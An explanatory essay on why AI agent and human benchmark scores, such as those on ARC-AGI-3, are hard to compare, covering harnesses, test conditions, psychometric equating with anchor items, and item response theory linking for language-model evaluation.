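# Comparing AI agents and people when they are tested under different conditions

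## What a test score depends on besides ability

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, with a fixed set of questions or tasks, a rule for marking the answers, and a published score. Many benchmarks also come with a human result, and company announcements and press reports often print the two numbers next to each other. However, the test conditions usually differ. The AI system and the people may have worked on different questions, with different aids and under different limits, so it takes further work to tell how much of the difference in scores comes from a difference in ability.

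A test score depends on the test taker's ability, the difficulty of the test form, the testing conditions, and the scoring rule that turns answers into a number. The test form is the particular set of questions or tasks, and the testing conditions are the tools, memory aids, time, money, instructions and interface that the test taker gets.

Two people with the same ability can get different test scores if the questions, the testing conditions or the marking differ. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good at arithmetic, and each gets 16 out of 20 sums right when they take the same test in the same room. If Ben's test had longer numbers, he might get only 12 right while Ana still got 16. If they took the same test but only Ana had scratch paper, Ben would have to carry digits in his head and might get 13. Even if both got 16 right and 4 wrong under the same conditions, Ana would score 16 if her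 marker counted only right answers, while Ben would score 14 if his took off half a point for each wrong one.

Luck moves scores as well, but it averages out over repeated tests. The missing scratch paper would cost Ben points every time.

An AI system's score can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes two rules for scoring a system that attempts the same task several times. One gives credit if at least one attempt succeeds, the other only if every attempt does. Over three attempts, a system that succeeds on 75% of single attempts has about a 98% chance of passing under the first rule and about a 42% chance under the second.

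In published comparisons, several of these conditions often differ at once. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, the two models ran at differently named effort settings, and the measure gave partial credit. Astra may well be better at this work, but the 5.5-point gap doesn't measure how much better.

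### Agents and harnesses

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. On its own it has no memory from one call to the next and no way to act. It answers one prompt and stops, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. To play a game or repair a program, the model needs software around it. That software sends the model a description of the situation, reads the reply, carries out the action that the reply names and sends back the result, round after round until the task ends or a limit stops it. The software is the harness, and an AI agent is the model and the harness together. (Some engineers keep a separate word, scaffold, for the instructions and tool descriptions. Here "harness" covers those too.)

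A test of an agent always tests a model and its harness together. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical computer tasks, *How good is your harness?* finds that choosing the best harness raises scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others.

Models process text in tokens, which are typically words or parts of words, and developers pay by the token. The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at one time. Apart from what the model learned in training, all the information it uses in a given step must fit in that window, including the instructions, the history so far and the latest result. When the text for a task no longer fits, the harness has to drop some of it, summarise it or store it elsewhere.

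### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, raises nearly all of these problems together. It consists of 135 small turn-based games. According to the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and a click. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy introduction. The Foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps 110 private. Of these, 55 are "semi-private" and used to test commercial models over the internet, where some leakage is possible, and 55 are fully private and reserved for the Foundation's own competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and an agent's score depends on how many actions it needs on each level compared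 with the people who finished that level. Moves in the game count as actions, but reasoning and tool calls do not.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. It also reports that Astra had passed the human baseline in action efficiency.

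### An agent's testing conditions and their human counterparts

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* aims to put people and AI systems through exactly the same procedure, so that neither gains from extra information or strategy. Some parts of the procedure are easy to match, such as the available moves, which people make with buttons and keys. Other parts have no exact equivalent, and the usual analogies are only partly accurate.

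The context window resembles working memory, the small amount that a person can hold in mind at once. Anthropic makes the same comparison, because models recall less accurately as the window fills up. But the window holds far more. One ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a figure of about one token per cell. A window of 175,000 tokens, the limit OpenAI used, therefore holds about forty complete screens, cell by cell, which no person could do. That is still a small part of a long game, since one of the Astra replays that ARC Prize quotes runs past frame 700. A person who forgets detail tends to keep the gist, but a harness that simply cuts off the oldest text removes both and leaves the rest word for word.

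Memory between steps is the agent's version of scratch paper, though the analogy is weakest here. Before each move, a model may produce a long stretch of private reasoning. ARC Prize's Standard harness, a minimal set-up that is the same for every provider, carries forward only the notes that the model puts in its reply. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own memory features: retained reasoning, which keeps the private reasoning available from one step to the next, and compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue without losing what it learned. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad but could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, whereas an agent in the Standard harness had its written notes but not its earlier private reasoning. Astra's two scores came from these two harnesses, neither of which reproduces the conditions under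 which the people were tested.

Giving an agent a code interpreter is like giving a person a calculator, except that the agent can use it to build tools for many kinds of job. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had nothing similar. It adds no tools by default in its official runs, but it acknowledges in its paper that a model may be using tools on the provider's servers, where ARC Prize cannot see them.

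Scores also depend on reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much a model reasons before it replies. The nearest human counterpart is a time limit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots the same model at several effort levels to show how more reasoning time affects its score. It describes a typical curve that climbs and then flattens, much as one would expect of people given longer to think. Astra's results in the Standard harness fit that curve less well. It scored 17.5% at low effort, 35.2% with the setting at "none" and 62.7% at the maximum, and the run at "none" cost $49,791, compared with $26,098 for the run at the maximum. ARC Prize does only one run per setting, so luck may account for some of this. Even so, a setting that can cost more when lowered is not much like a time limit. The human testers did have a time limit. They were prompted to wrap up after 20 minutes on a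 game and had to stop at 30. The Foundation's paper instead limits agents to five times the median human number of moves on each level.

The test conditions also differ in two smaller ways that are hard to equate. People see a coloured picture, while the model receives the grid as text. The model is also told briefly that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The human testers got no instructions about the particular game, but they were paid $5 for each one they solved.

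### Same score, same ability, same efficiency

Reports about Astra often mixed several claims. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* covered the 99.9% score, the comparison of Astra's action counts with people's, and a suggestion by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that people might later look back on Astra as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that learns and reasons as a person does. ARC Prize was more careful, claiming that Astra had matched and surpassed people by its own measure of action efficiency, but saying it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Someone comparing an agent with people may claim that the agent got the same score, that it is as able, or that it is as efficient, and none of these claims follows from another without further evidence.

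The most modest claim is that an agent got the same score as people. It requires a score for each side, calculated by the same rule, from enough runs to rule out luck. But there may be more than one human score. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, which is true in the sense that it admitted a game only if at least two of its ten testers finished it. OpenAI estimated from the published gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under the benchmark's own scoring rule. An agent that scored 50% would be far below people by the first figure and slightly above them by the second. Comparisons between two agents can also go wrong. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra's score came from the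 Provider Adapter harness and GPT-5.6 Sol's came from the Standard harness.

Claiming that an agent is as able as a person implies that it would do as well on tasks neither has tried. Equal scores support this claim only if other explanations for them are ruled out. The agent and the person must have taken the same form of the test, or there must be a sound way to convert scores between forms. The testing conditions must match, or someone must have shown that the differences don't affect scores. The tasks must also draw on the same ability in both. If people solve a puzzle by reasoning and an agent solves it because its training data included a similar one, equal scores on that puzzle don't show that they reason equally well.

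The Foundation's own documents on ARC-AGI-3 conflict about whether the public or private games are harder. Its paper describes the public games as intentionally easier than the private ones, for both people and AI. Its testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private set, and that scores on the semi-private set should be higher. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit the paper better. OpenAI reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games in ARC Prize's own harness, while its official score is 7.8%, and the official leaderboard is reserved for private games. But this is only one model, and its public score may be higher partly because models are more likely to have seen the public games before. Comparing a person's result on the public games with an agent's result on the private ones requires knowing which set is harder and by how much.

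A claim that two test takers are equally efficient should specify the resource, because a test taker can use little of one resource and a lot of another. ARC Prize counts actions. Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also claims efficiency gains, but measures them in minutes. It reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with roughly 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result implies the other. ARC Prize uses its count of actions to cover time, computation, data and risk, a choice its paper calls "opinionated".

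The evidence has to specify the resource, count it the same way for people and agents, and compare them at the same level of success, since a test taker who gives up early also uses few actions. It also has to include the limits on each side's other resources. When moves are limited but thinking isn't, a player can plan for longer and make fewer moves. The human testers had at most half an hour per game to do this.

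## How anchor items make different test forms comparable

Ben lost four points because his arithmetic test had longer numbers than Ana's, not because of his arithmetic. Exam boards face the same problem every year. They can't reuse last year's questions, because some candidates will have seen them. They write a new form to the same specification, but it usually turns out a little easier or harder than the old one. Equating is the statistical procedure that corrects for this difference. If it works, a candidate can expect the same reported score on either form.

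Test developers have needed several forms since at least the First World War, when the US Army selected recruits with an intelligence test called the Army Alpha. According to *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), the test's developers made several forms to prevent cheating. They assigned questions to the forms at random, checked how difficult each form was, and treated raw scores on the forms that passed this check as interchangeable. In 1941, the SAT, the American college admissions test, started using anchor items to equate its forms.

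### Who takes which form

Kolen (1988), in *Traditional Equating Methodology*, gives the example of a 100-question test with an average score of 72 on form 1 and 77 on form 2. The meaning of the five-point gap depends on who took each form.

In a single-group design, the same people take both forms. Form 2 is then five points easier on average, if the order of the forms had no effect. People may tire during the second form or do better on it because of practice, so testers usually give half of them form 2 first. The drawback is that everyone must take two tests.

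In a random-groups design, each person takes only one form. The testers hand out the forms alternately, so the two groups differ only by chance, and the gap between their scores again measures the difference in difficulty between the forms. This takes half as much of each person's time but requires more people, since no one's score on one form can be compared with their own score on the other.

Often neither design is possible. If one group takes form 1 in February and another takes form 2 in August, the August group may have scored higher because its form was easier, its members were more able, or both. Anchor items help to tell these explanations apart. In Kolen's example, both forms include the same 20 questions. The February group gets 65% of them right and the August group gets 75%. The August group is 10 percentage points ahead on these identical questions but only 5 points ahead on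 the whole test, which suggests that form 2 is harder. Kolen warns that this is a considerable simplification and that a proper equating might reverse the conclusion.

People and AI agents are different groups in this sense, so comparing them across forms would normally require anchor items. But an agent can take both forms without fatigue or practice effects if the harness starts each run afresh and nobody retrains the model between runs. This makes the single-group design much easier to use with agents than with people.

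### Converting the scores

Mean equating is the simplest method. It adds the difference between the two averages to every score:

y = x + mean(Y) − mean(X)

Here x is a score on form X and y is the matching score on form Y. If one group averages 72 on form X and 77 on form Y, a 60 on form X matches a 65 on form Y. This assumes that form Y is five points easier for test takers of every ability.

Linear equating also allows for a difference in spread. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far scores typically lie from the average, and linear equating matches scores that lie the same number of SDs above or below it:

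y = mean(Y) + [SD(Y) ÷ SD(X)] × [x − mean(X)]

Suppose the SD is 10 on form 1 and 8 on form 2. A 92 on form 1 is two SDs above the average, so it matches the score two SDs above the average on form 2, which is 77 + 2 × 8 = 93. Mean equating would have given 97.

Equipercentile equating matches scores by rank. If 70% of the group score 78 or less on form 1, and 70% score 81 or less on form 2, then 78 matches 81. In symbols:

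y = G⁻¹(F(x))

F(x) is the share of the group that scores x or less on form X, and G⁻¹ gives the score on form Y that the same share scores at or below. The conversion can follow a curve, which is useful when one form is much easier for weak test takers but no easier for strong ones. It takes more data to estimate than the linear formula. When the two score distributions have similar shapes, the linear formula gives nearly the same answer.

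Equipercentile equating is difficult in practice because test scores are usually whole numbers, so there may be no score that, for example, exactly 70% of people reach or fall below. Kernel equating deals with this by spreading each whole-number score into a bell curve. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) describes the procedure in five steps. The analyst smooths out irregularities in the observed scores, estimates how the population of interest would score on each form, spreads out the whole-number scores, matches the percentiles, and estimates the error. The result is close to the linear conversion when the bell curves are very wide and close to the equipercentile conversion when they are narrow.

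All these methods match the scores of equally able groups. If an exam board applied them directly to its February and August groups, it would treat the groups as equally able and remove any real difference in ability from the scores. Kolen points out that a candidate who knew this should take the test with the weaker group.

### A worked example with anchor items

Suppose group 1 takes form X and averages 24, while group 2 takes form Y and averages 26, with an SD of 6 in both groups. Both groups also answer a separate set of anchor items, which don't count towards their scores on either form. Group 1 averages 6 on the anchor items and group 2 averages 7, with an SD of 2 in both groups.

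Chained linear equating uses the linear formula twice. It converts form X to the anchor within group 1, then converts the anchor to form Y within group 2. With V for the anchor and small numbers for the groups, the formulas in Brennan (2006), *Chained Linear Equating*, amount to:

v = mean₁(V) + [SD₁(V) ÷ SD₁(X)] × [x − mean₁(X)]

y = mean₂(Y) + [SD₂(Y) ÷ SD₂(V)] × [v − mean₂(V)]

Group 1 averages 24 on form X and 6 on the anchor, so a 24 on form X matches a 6 on the anchor. In group 2, a 6 on the anchor is one point, or half an SD, below average. Half an SD below group 2's average on form Y is 26 − 3 = 23, so a 24 on form X matches a 23 on form Y.

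The same calculation converts any other form X score x to x − 1 on form Y, so form Y is one point harder than form X. The raw average on form Y is two points higher only because group 2 is more able. Group 2's lead of half an SD on the anchor corresponds to three points on form Y, and the extra difficulty reduces that lead to two.

Each of the two conversions uses data from only one group. To join them, the analyst has to assume that each would have come out the same in the other group. Nobody can check this directly, because group 1 never took form Y and group 2 never took form X.

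Other methods make different assumptions and give slightly different answers. Brennan compares chained equating with the Tucker and Levine methods. The three methods differ in how many points on the full form correspond to each point of difference on the anchor. In the example, the number is three for chained equating. If the correlation between the anchor and the forms is 0.8 and group 1 is the population of interest, the number is 2.4 for the Tucker method and about 3.4 for the Levine method. A 24 on form X would then match 23.6 on form Y by the Tucker method and 22.6 by the Levine method.

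The choice between chained and Tucker-type equating matters more when the groups differ greatly. Moses reports that chained methods tend to have less error than Tucker-type methods when group differences are large, and more error when they are small. People and AI agents often get very different results, so chained equating would usually be safer for comparing them.

The anchor should be a small version of the whole test, with similar content and average difficulty. The traditional minimum is 20 items, or 20% of the test. Test takers must try as hard on the anchor items as on the rest, which they may not do if they realise that those items don't count. Testers also check for differential item functioning, where an item is easier for one group than for another at the same level of ability, and may remove anchor items that show it.

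### When only one group has a tool

Now suppose everyone in group 2 used a calculator throughout the test and nobody in group 1 did. The averages are the same as before, 7 on the anchor and 26 on form Y, so the calculation still matches 24 on form X with 23 on form Y. Whether that match is correct depends on what group 2 would have scored without the calculator, which nobody observed. The table gives four possibilities, assuming the calculator doesn't change the SDs. The "correct match" is the one for people without a calculator.

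| Points the calculator added to group 2's averages | Group 2's anchor average without it | Group 2's form Y average without it | Correct match for 24 on X | Calculated match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 26 | 23 | 23 |
| 1 on the anchor and 3 on form Y | 6 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 1 on the anchor only | 6 | 26 | 26 | 23 |
| 3 on form Y only | 7 | 23 | 20 | 23 |

If the calculator adds one point on the anchor and three on form Y, it raises scores by half an SD on both, and the conversion between the forms is correct. But group 2 still appears to be half an SD abler than group 1, although the two groups would have tied on the anchor without the calculator. This happens because equating adjusts for the difficulty of the form but not for the calculator's effect.

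The conversion is also wrong if the calculator helps only on the anchor, perhaps because the anchor items involve long sums. It then makes form Y look one point harder than form X when form Y is really two points easier. If the calculator helps only on form Y, the conversion makes form Y look one point harder when it's really four points harder.

All four rows produce exactly the same data, so a better formula or a longer anchor wouldn't show which one is true. The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software, explains that users of anchor items have to assume the anchor accounts for all the difference in ability between the groups. But anchor scores also reflect everything else that affects a group's performance. Since everyone in group 2 had a calculator and nobody in group 1 did, the data can't separate the effect of the calculator from the ability of the people using it.

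This is the main limit of anchor items when comparing people and AI agents. If an agent has a code interpreter and the people being tested don't, the agent is in the same position as group 2. Giving the agent and the people some of the same tasks would help show whether one form is harder, but not how well the agent would have done without the interpreter. Measuring that requires testing the same agent with and without it.

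Choosing anchor items that represent the whole test solves part of the problem. Kolen describes two groups that are equally good overall but have different strengths. Group A gets 70% of one type of question right and 80% of another, while group B gets 80% and 70%. On a test with equal numbers of each type, both groups average 75%. If three-quarters of the anchor items are of the type that suits group B, group A gets 72.5% of them right and group B gets 77.5%, so group B wrongly appears more able. A tool that helps with only some types of question has a similar effect. An anchor with the same mix of questions as the forms would reflect the tool's average benefit, which could keep the conversion accurate, although the benefit would still count as ability.

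The same difficulty arises when exam boards have no anchor items and use other information about the groups, such as school grades or results in another exam. Vařejková and colleagues simulated a case in which the two groups also took different forms of the other exam, one harder than the other. Using those results unadjusted biased the conversion. Equating that exam's two forms first reduced the bias, particularly when its scores were distributed differently in the two groups and correlated strongly with scores on the main test. Researchers would need anchor results obtained both with and without a tool to make a similar correction for it.

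Exam boards have faced a milder version of this problem when moving tests from paper to computers. Moses describes studies for two large school assessments, the American NAEP and the international TIMSS, which found that questions were harder for fourth and eighth graders on a computer. Other studies have found little difference between paper and screen. When there is a difference, testers can estimate an adjustment, but Moses doesn't consider this equating and doesn't expect the scores to be interchangeable. Moving from paper to a screen is a small change compared with the difference between a person looking at a coloured game and an agent reading it as text.

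### The requirements for equating

Moses lists six requirements that two forms and the conversion between them should meet:

- Both forms measure the same ability, or construct.
- People take both forms under the same conditions, including the instructions, timing, aids and scoring.
- Both forms are highly and equally reliable, meaning that luck affects scores little and to the same extent.
- The conversion is symmetrical, so that converting a score from X to Y and back again gives the original score.
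- The conversion is equitable, so that at any level of ability it makes no difference to the test taker which form they get.
- The conversion is population invariant, so that it comes out the same whichever group supplies the data.

He describes these as aspirations that real tests don't meet perfectly. Comparisons between people and agents usually fail the requirement of equal conditions and may fail others.

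The strict form of the equity requirement comes from a 1980 book by the psychometrician Frederic Lord. For people of a given ability, each possible score after conversion must be as likely on one form as on the other, so matching average scores isn't enough. Lord argued that two forms can meet this standard only if both are perfectly reliable, which real tests never are, or if they are already interchangeable and don't need equating.

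Suppose one test has 10 questions, another has 40 of the same kind, and the pass mark on both is 60%. A candidate with a 50% chance of getting each question right will average 50% on either test, but has about a 38% chance of passing the short test and only a 13% chance of passing the long one, because luck matters more when there are fewer questions. A stronger candidate, with a 70% chance on each question, has about an 85% chance of passing the short test and a 94% chance of passing the long one. So if both want to pass, only the weaker candidate should choose the short test.

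Changing the conversion doesn't solve this. If the examiners raise the pass mark on the short test to 7 out of 10, the weaker candidate's chance of passing falls to 17%, close to the 13% on the long test. But the stronger candidate's chance falls to 65%, much further than before from the 94% on the long test. Two forms of the same length can have a similar problem if one is harder, because the harder form measures strong test takers more precisely than the easier form does, and weak ones less precisely.

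Lord's argument is correct, but exam boards still equate test forms. When they build forms to the same specification and make them long enough, the remaining unfairness can be small. They can also aim for a weaker standard called first-order equity, which requires only that people of the same ability get the same average score on both forms. The short and long tests above meet it. Lord's objection matters more for agent benchmarks when they have few tasks and testers run each task only once, because luck then affects the score more.

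Population invariance is easier to test. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, proposed measuring how much the conversion changes from one group to another. At a given score, the analyst subtracts the overall conversion from each group's conversion and squares the result. The analyst then averages the squares, giving larger groups more weight, takes the square root, and divides by the SD of form Y.

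Suppose a conversion based on people matches 24 on form X with 23 on form Y, while one based on an equal number of agents matches it with 26. If the combined data give 24.5, each group differs from the overall result by 1.5 points, or 0.25 standard deviations if the SD is 6. Exam boards often ignore differences smaller than half a point on the reported scale, so a difference of 1.5 points would be serious if the forms reported whole points, and one conversion couldn't be used for both people and agents.

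Anyone who equates forms of a benchmark will probably need this check. A single agent produces only one score per run, so the conversion would usually have to come from people's results. Moses warns that some of the most serious problems in equating arise when testers estimate a conversion in one group and apply it to other groups or other testing conditions. Adjusting an agent's score with a conversion based on people would apply it to both a different group and different testing conditions.

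### Concordance and prediction

When two tests differ too much for equating, researchers can still use weaker kinds of linking, such as a concordance, which is a table of matching scores on two tests with similar purposes but different specifications. For example, American colleges accept both the SAT and the ACT, and the two testing organisations have published concordances between them. Researchers can calculate a concordance in the same way as in equipercentile equating, but the matching scores aren't interchangeable, and the table may be wrong for groups unlike the one whose scores were used to make it.

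Moses gives the example of a concordance, a table of matching scores, between the ACT total and the combined verbal and mathematics score on the SAT. Mathematics made up 25% of the ACT total and 50% of the SAT total, and the matching scores differed between men and women and between ethnic groups. An AI model whose mathematics is much better than its reading, or the reverse, could depart from the table more than these groups did. If a model and a student get the same SAT score, we can't infer from a concordance based on students that the model would also get the student's ACT score.

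Dorans has argued that testers should publish a concordance only if the correlation between the tests is at least 0.866. At that level, knowing someone's score on one test halves the uncertainty about their score on the other. Below it, he recommends prediction, which estimates the score that a person with a given result on one test is likely to get on the other:

predicted y = mean(Y) + correlation × [SD(Y) ÷ SD(X)] × [x − mean(X)]

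Prediction uses the linear equating formula with the correlation added, which pulls predicted scores towards the average. Suppose a group takes both tests and averages 24 on X and 23 on Y, with an SD of 6 on each and a correlation of 0.8 between them. For someone who scored 36 on X, linear equating gives 35 on Y, but the best prediction is 32.6, because part of a very high score is usually luck or a strength that the other test doesn't measure. Predicting in the other direction, a 32.6 on Y gives 31.7 on X, not the original 36. Because prediction isn't symmetrical, it can't count as equating. It also requires a group that has taken both tests, and it works best for people similar to that group.

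### Are the public or private ARC-AGI-3 games harder?

The public and semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 are effectively two forms of one test, but sources disagree about which form is harder. *ARC-AGI-3*, a paper from April 2026, describes the public games as easier. ARC Prize's testing policy, which is later since it discusses GPT-6 Astra, describes them as harder but doesn't explain the change.

Under the policy, ARC Prize also uses the relative difficulty of the two sets to check a new high score from an outside submission before accepting it. It expects the semi-private score to be higher than the public one and accepts a difference of up to 15 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's public score is 5.5 points higher than its official one, although OpenAI ran the public test and ARC Prize ran the official one. That gap would still be within the allowed range. Any model that scores below 15% on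 both sets would also pass, so the rule provides little information about weak models.

The scoring rule compares an agent's actions with the human baseline, so if a private game takes both people and the agent twice as many actions, the agent's score stays the same, as long as it still finishes. The private games could therefore be harder for everyone without lowering scores. This might explain part of the disagreement, although the policy's claim is that the public games are harder, not just that agents score lower on them.

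It's also unclear whether the sets are similar enough to equate. According to the paper, the private games cover more kinds of game mechanics, overlap little with the public ones and differ from them by design. Exam boards, by contrast, build their forms to be as alike as possible. Even with good data, a conversion between the public and semi-private scores might be closer to a concordance than an equating.

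A single-group study could show which set is harder for people, and the Foundation may already have much of the data. It recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 people on 414 candidate games, or about six attempts per person, and sorted the finished games into sets after testing. Many of those people therefore probably played games from both sets. The Foundation could compare each person's results on the two sets and publish the averages without revealing the private games. It would have to leave out attempts at versions that it later revised, and check that people didn't tend to play the public games earlier or later in a session than the private ones.

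A new study could avoid these problems by recruiting 200 people who had never played the games and giving each of them four randomly chosen public games and four semi-private ones in random order. The Foundation's testers spent a median of 7.4 minutes on an attempt, so eight games should fit into its usual 90-minute session. With 800 attempts on each set, the standard error of the difference in completion rates would be at most about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect any large difference. At the fees the Foundation paid its testers, the study would cost $23,000 to $28,000 before bonuses, about as much as Astra's run at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

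Agents need a separate comparison, in which the same model plays both sets several times in the same harness at the same effort setting. Prior exposure to the public games is harder to rule out. Models released before the full public set can't have trained on it, apart from three games that the Foundation published in 2025. But the best of those models scored only 0.5% on the semi-private games when the benchmark came out, which is too close to zero to show much. Astra's 99.9% is too close to the maximum. The Foundation would need a model with a middling score. It could avoid the exposure problem by making new, unpublished games to the same specification as the public ones.

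A single conversion between the two sets of games might not work for both people and agents, because the public games could be easier for people but harder for agents.

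## Putting AI models and benchmarks on one scale

Equating converts total scores between test forms, whereas item response theory uses individual answers to estimate each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. Once analysts know how difficult the questions are, they can estimate ability from any selection of them, so people who answered different questions can still get comparable results. AI researchers have started using the method on benchmarks, with AI models as the test takers.

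### From one parameter to three

The one-parameter model gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−(θ − b))]

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and e is about 2.718. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

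This assumes that every item separates strong test takers from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model drops that assumption by adding the item's discrimination, a:

P = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

If the discrimination, a, is 2, a test-taker whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, compared with 73% if a is 1 and 62% if a is 0.5. Badly worded questions often have low discrimination because greater ability hardly helps in answering them.

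The three-parameter model also allows for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c) ÷ [1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

The guessing parameter, c, is the chance that a very weak test taker gets the item right. It's usually around 0.25 for items with four options. With c at 0.25, a test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of getting it right.

Nobody observes abilities or difficulties directly. Software searches for the values that make the actual pattern of right and wrong answers most likely.

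### Why two scales need linking

If an analyst adds 10 to every ability and every difficulty, the predictions stay the same because the gaps between abilities and difficulties haven't changed. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. In the two- and three-parameter models the unit is arbitrary too, since doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions the same. Analysts usually fix the zero point and the unit by giving the group they tested an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

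Abilities can't be compared directly when one team fits the statistical model to people's answers and another fits it to AI models' answers. Both groups will average 0, even if one is much more able than the other. An ability of 1 means one standard deviation above the average person on the first scale and one standard deviation above the average AI model on the second.

Anchor items can connect the two scales. If an item is equally hard for people and AI models of the same ability, any difference between its two difficulty estimates must come from the scales (or from luck). Mean-sigma linking finds the conversion by matching the mean and SD of the anchor difficulties, much as linear equating does with scores:

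A = SD(anchors on scale 1) ÷ SD(anchors on scale 2)

B = mean(anchors on scale 1) − A × mean(anchors on scale 2)

ability on scale 1 = A × (ability on scale 2) + B

Difficulties convert in the same way as abilities.

Characteristic-curve linking uses discrimination and guessing as well as difficulty. An item's characteristic curve shows the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability. The analyst chooses A and B so that the anchors' curves from the two fits lie as close together as possible. This helps because different combinations of difficulty, discrimination and guessing can produce nearly the same curve. Mean-sigma linking uses only the difficulties, so when the two fits settle on different combinations, the resulting gap in difficulty can be wrongly attributed to a difference between the scales.

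### An example with a leaked anchor

Suppose three anchor items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on a scale fitted to people, and −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 on one fitted to AI models. Both fits use the one-parameter model.

| Anchor | Human scale | Model scale | Difference | Model scale if anchor 3 leaked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
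| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| Mean | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The spread is the same on both scales, so A is 1 and B is 0.5. An AI model with an ability of 1 on the model scale has an ability of 1.5 on the human scale. Its chance of getting the first anchor item right stays at 92%, because the gap between its ability and the item's difficulty is 2.5 on both scales.

Now suppose the third anchor has leaked into the training data, so nearly all the models get it right and its difficulty on the model scale drops to −2.5. If the other estimates don't move, B becomes 1.5, and the same AI model appears to have an ability of 2.5. The analyst would expect it to get 73% of items at difficulty 1.5 right, but it would actually get 50%. Every model is overrated by one unit, so their ranking doesn't change, but the comparison with people is wrong.

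The SD of the three difficulties is the same as before the leak, so an analyst can't detect the leak from the mean-sigma formula alone. Calculated separately, the adjustment is to add 0.5 for two of the anchors and 3.5 for the third. An analyst who noticed this would drop the third anchor. Using more anchors also reduces the error, and with 20 of them, one leak of this size would shift the result by only 0.15.

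But checking for outliers doesn't reveal an effect that is the same for all the anchors. If the models had a tool that made every item one unit easier, all three anchors would give a B of 1.5. As with the calculator in equating, the tool's help would count as ability.

### Linking through shared test takers

Test takers can also serve as anchors. If the same people answer two sets of items, analysts can fit a model to each set separately, then shift and stretch one scale until those people have the same average ability and spread on both. This method, called common-person linking, resembles the single-group design in equating.

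In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted the three-parameter model to five older benchmarks, using models' answers from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. They removed items that nearly every model got right and items that hardly separated strong models from weak ones, which left 9,417. Fitting a whole benchmark at once would have taken too much computation, so they split each one into between 6 and 50 subsets of at least 100 items and fitted each subset separately. They could link the subsets because every model had answered every item, with at least 3,467 models on each benchmark. Exam boards could hardly do this with people, because thousands of them would each have to answer up to 5,600 questions, the number of items left in the largest benchmark.

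ATLAS is a program designed to make testing AI models cheaper. It starts with an item of middling difficulty and updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer. It then picks the next item at random from the five that would be most informative at that ability. Testing ends once the model has answered at least 30 items and the standard error of the estimate has fallen to a chosen limit, or after 500 items.

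Li and colleagues tried this on several hundred other models and compared the results with ability estimates based on all the items. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, 41 items gave an average error of 0.157 on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3, while 100 random items gave 0.240. The advantage was smaller on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. There, 70 items gave an error of 0.155, compared with 0.167 for 100 random ones.

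These errors are about twice as large as expected. The stopping rule limited the standard error to 0.1, which should give an average error of about 0.08. ATLAS met that standard on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with an average error of 0.064. Estimates of item difficulty may also go out of date. On ARC, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC Prize's games, the average error was 0.084 when the tested models were a random sample. It rose to 0.126 when the researchers estimated the difficulties from models released before May 2024 and tested later ones.

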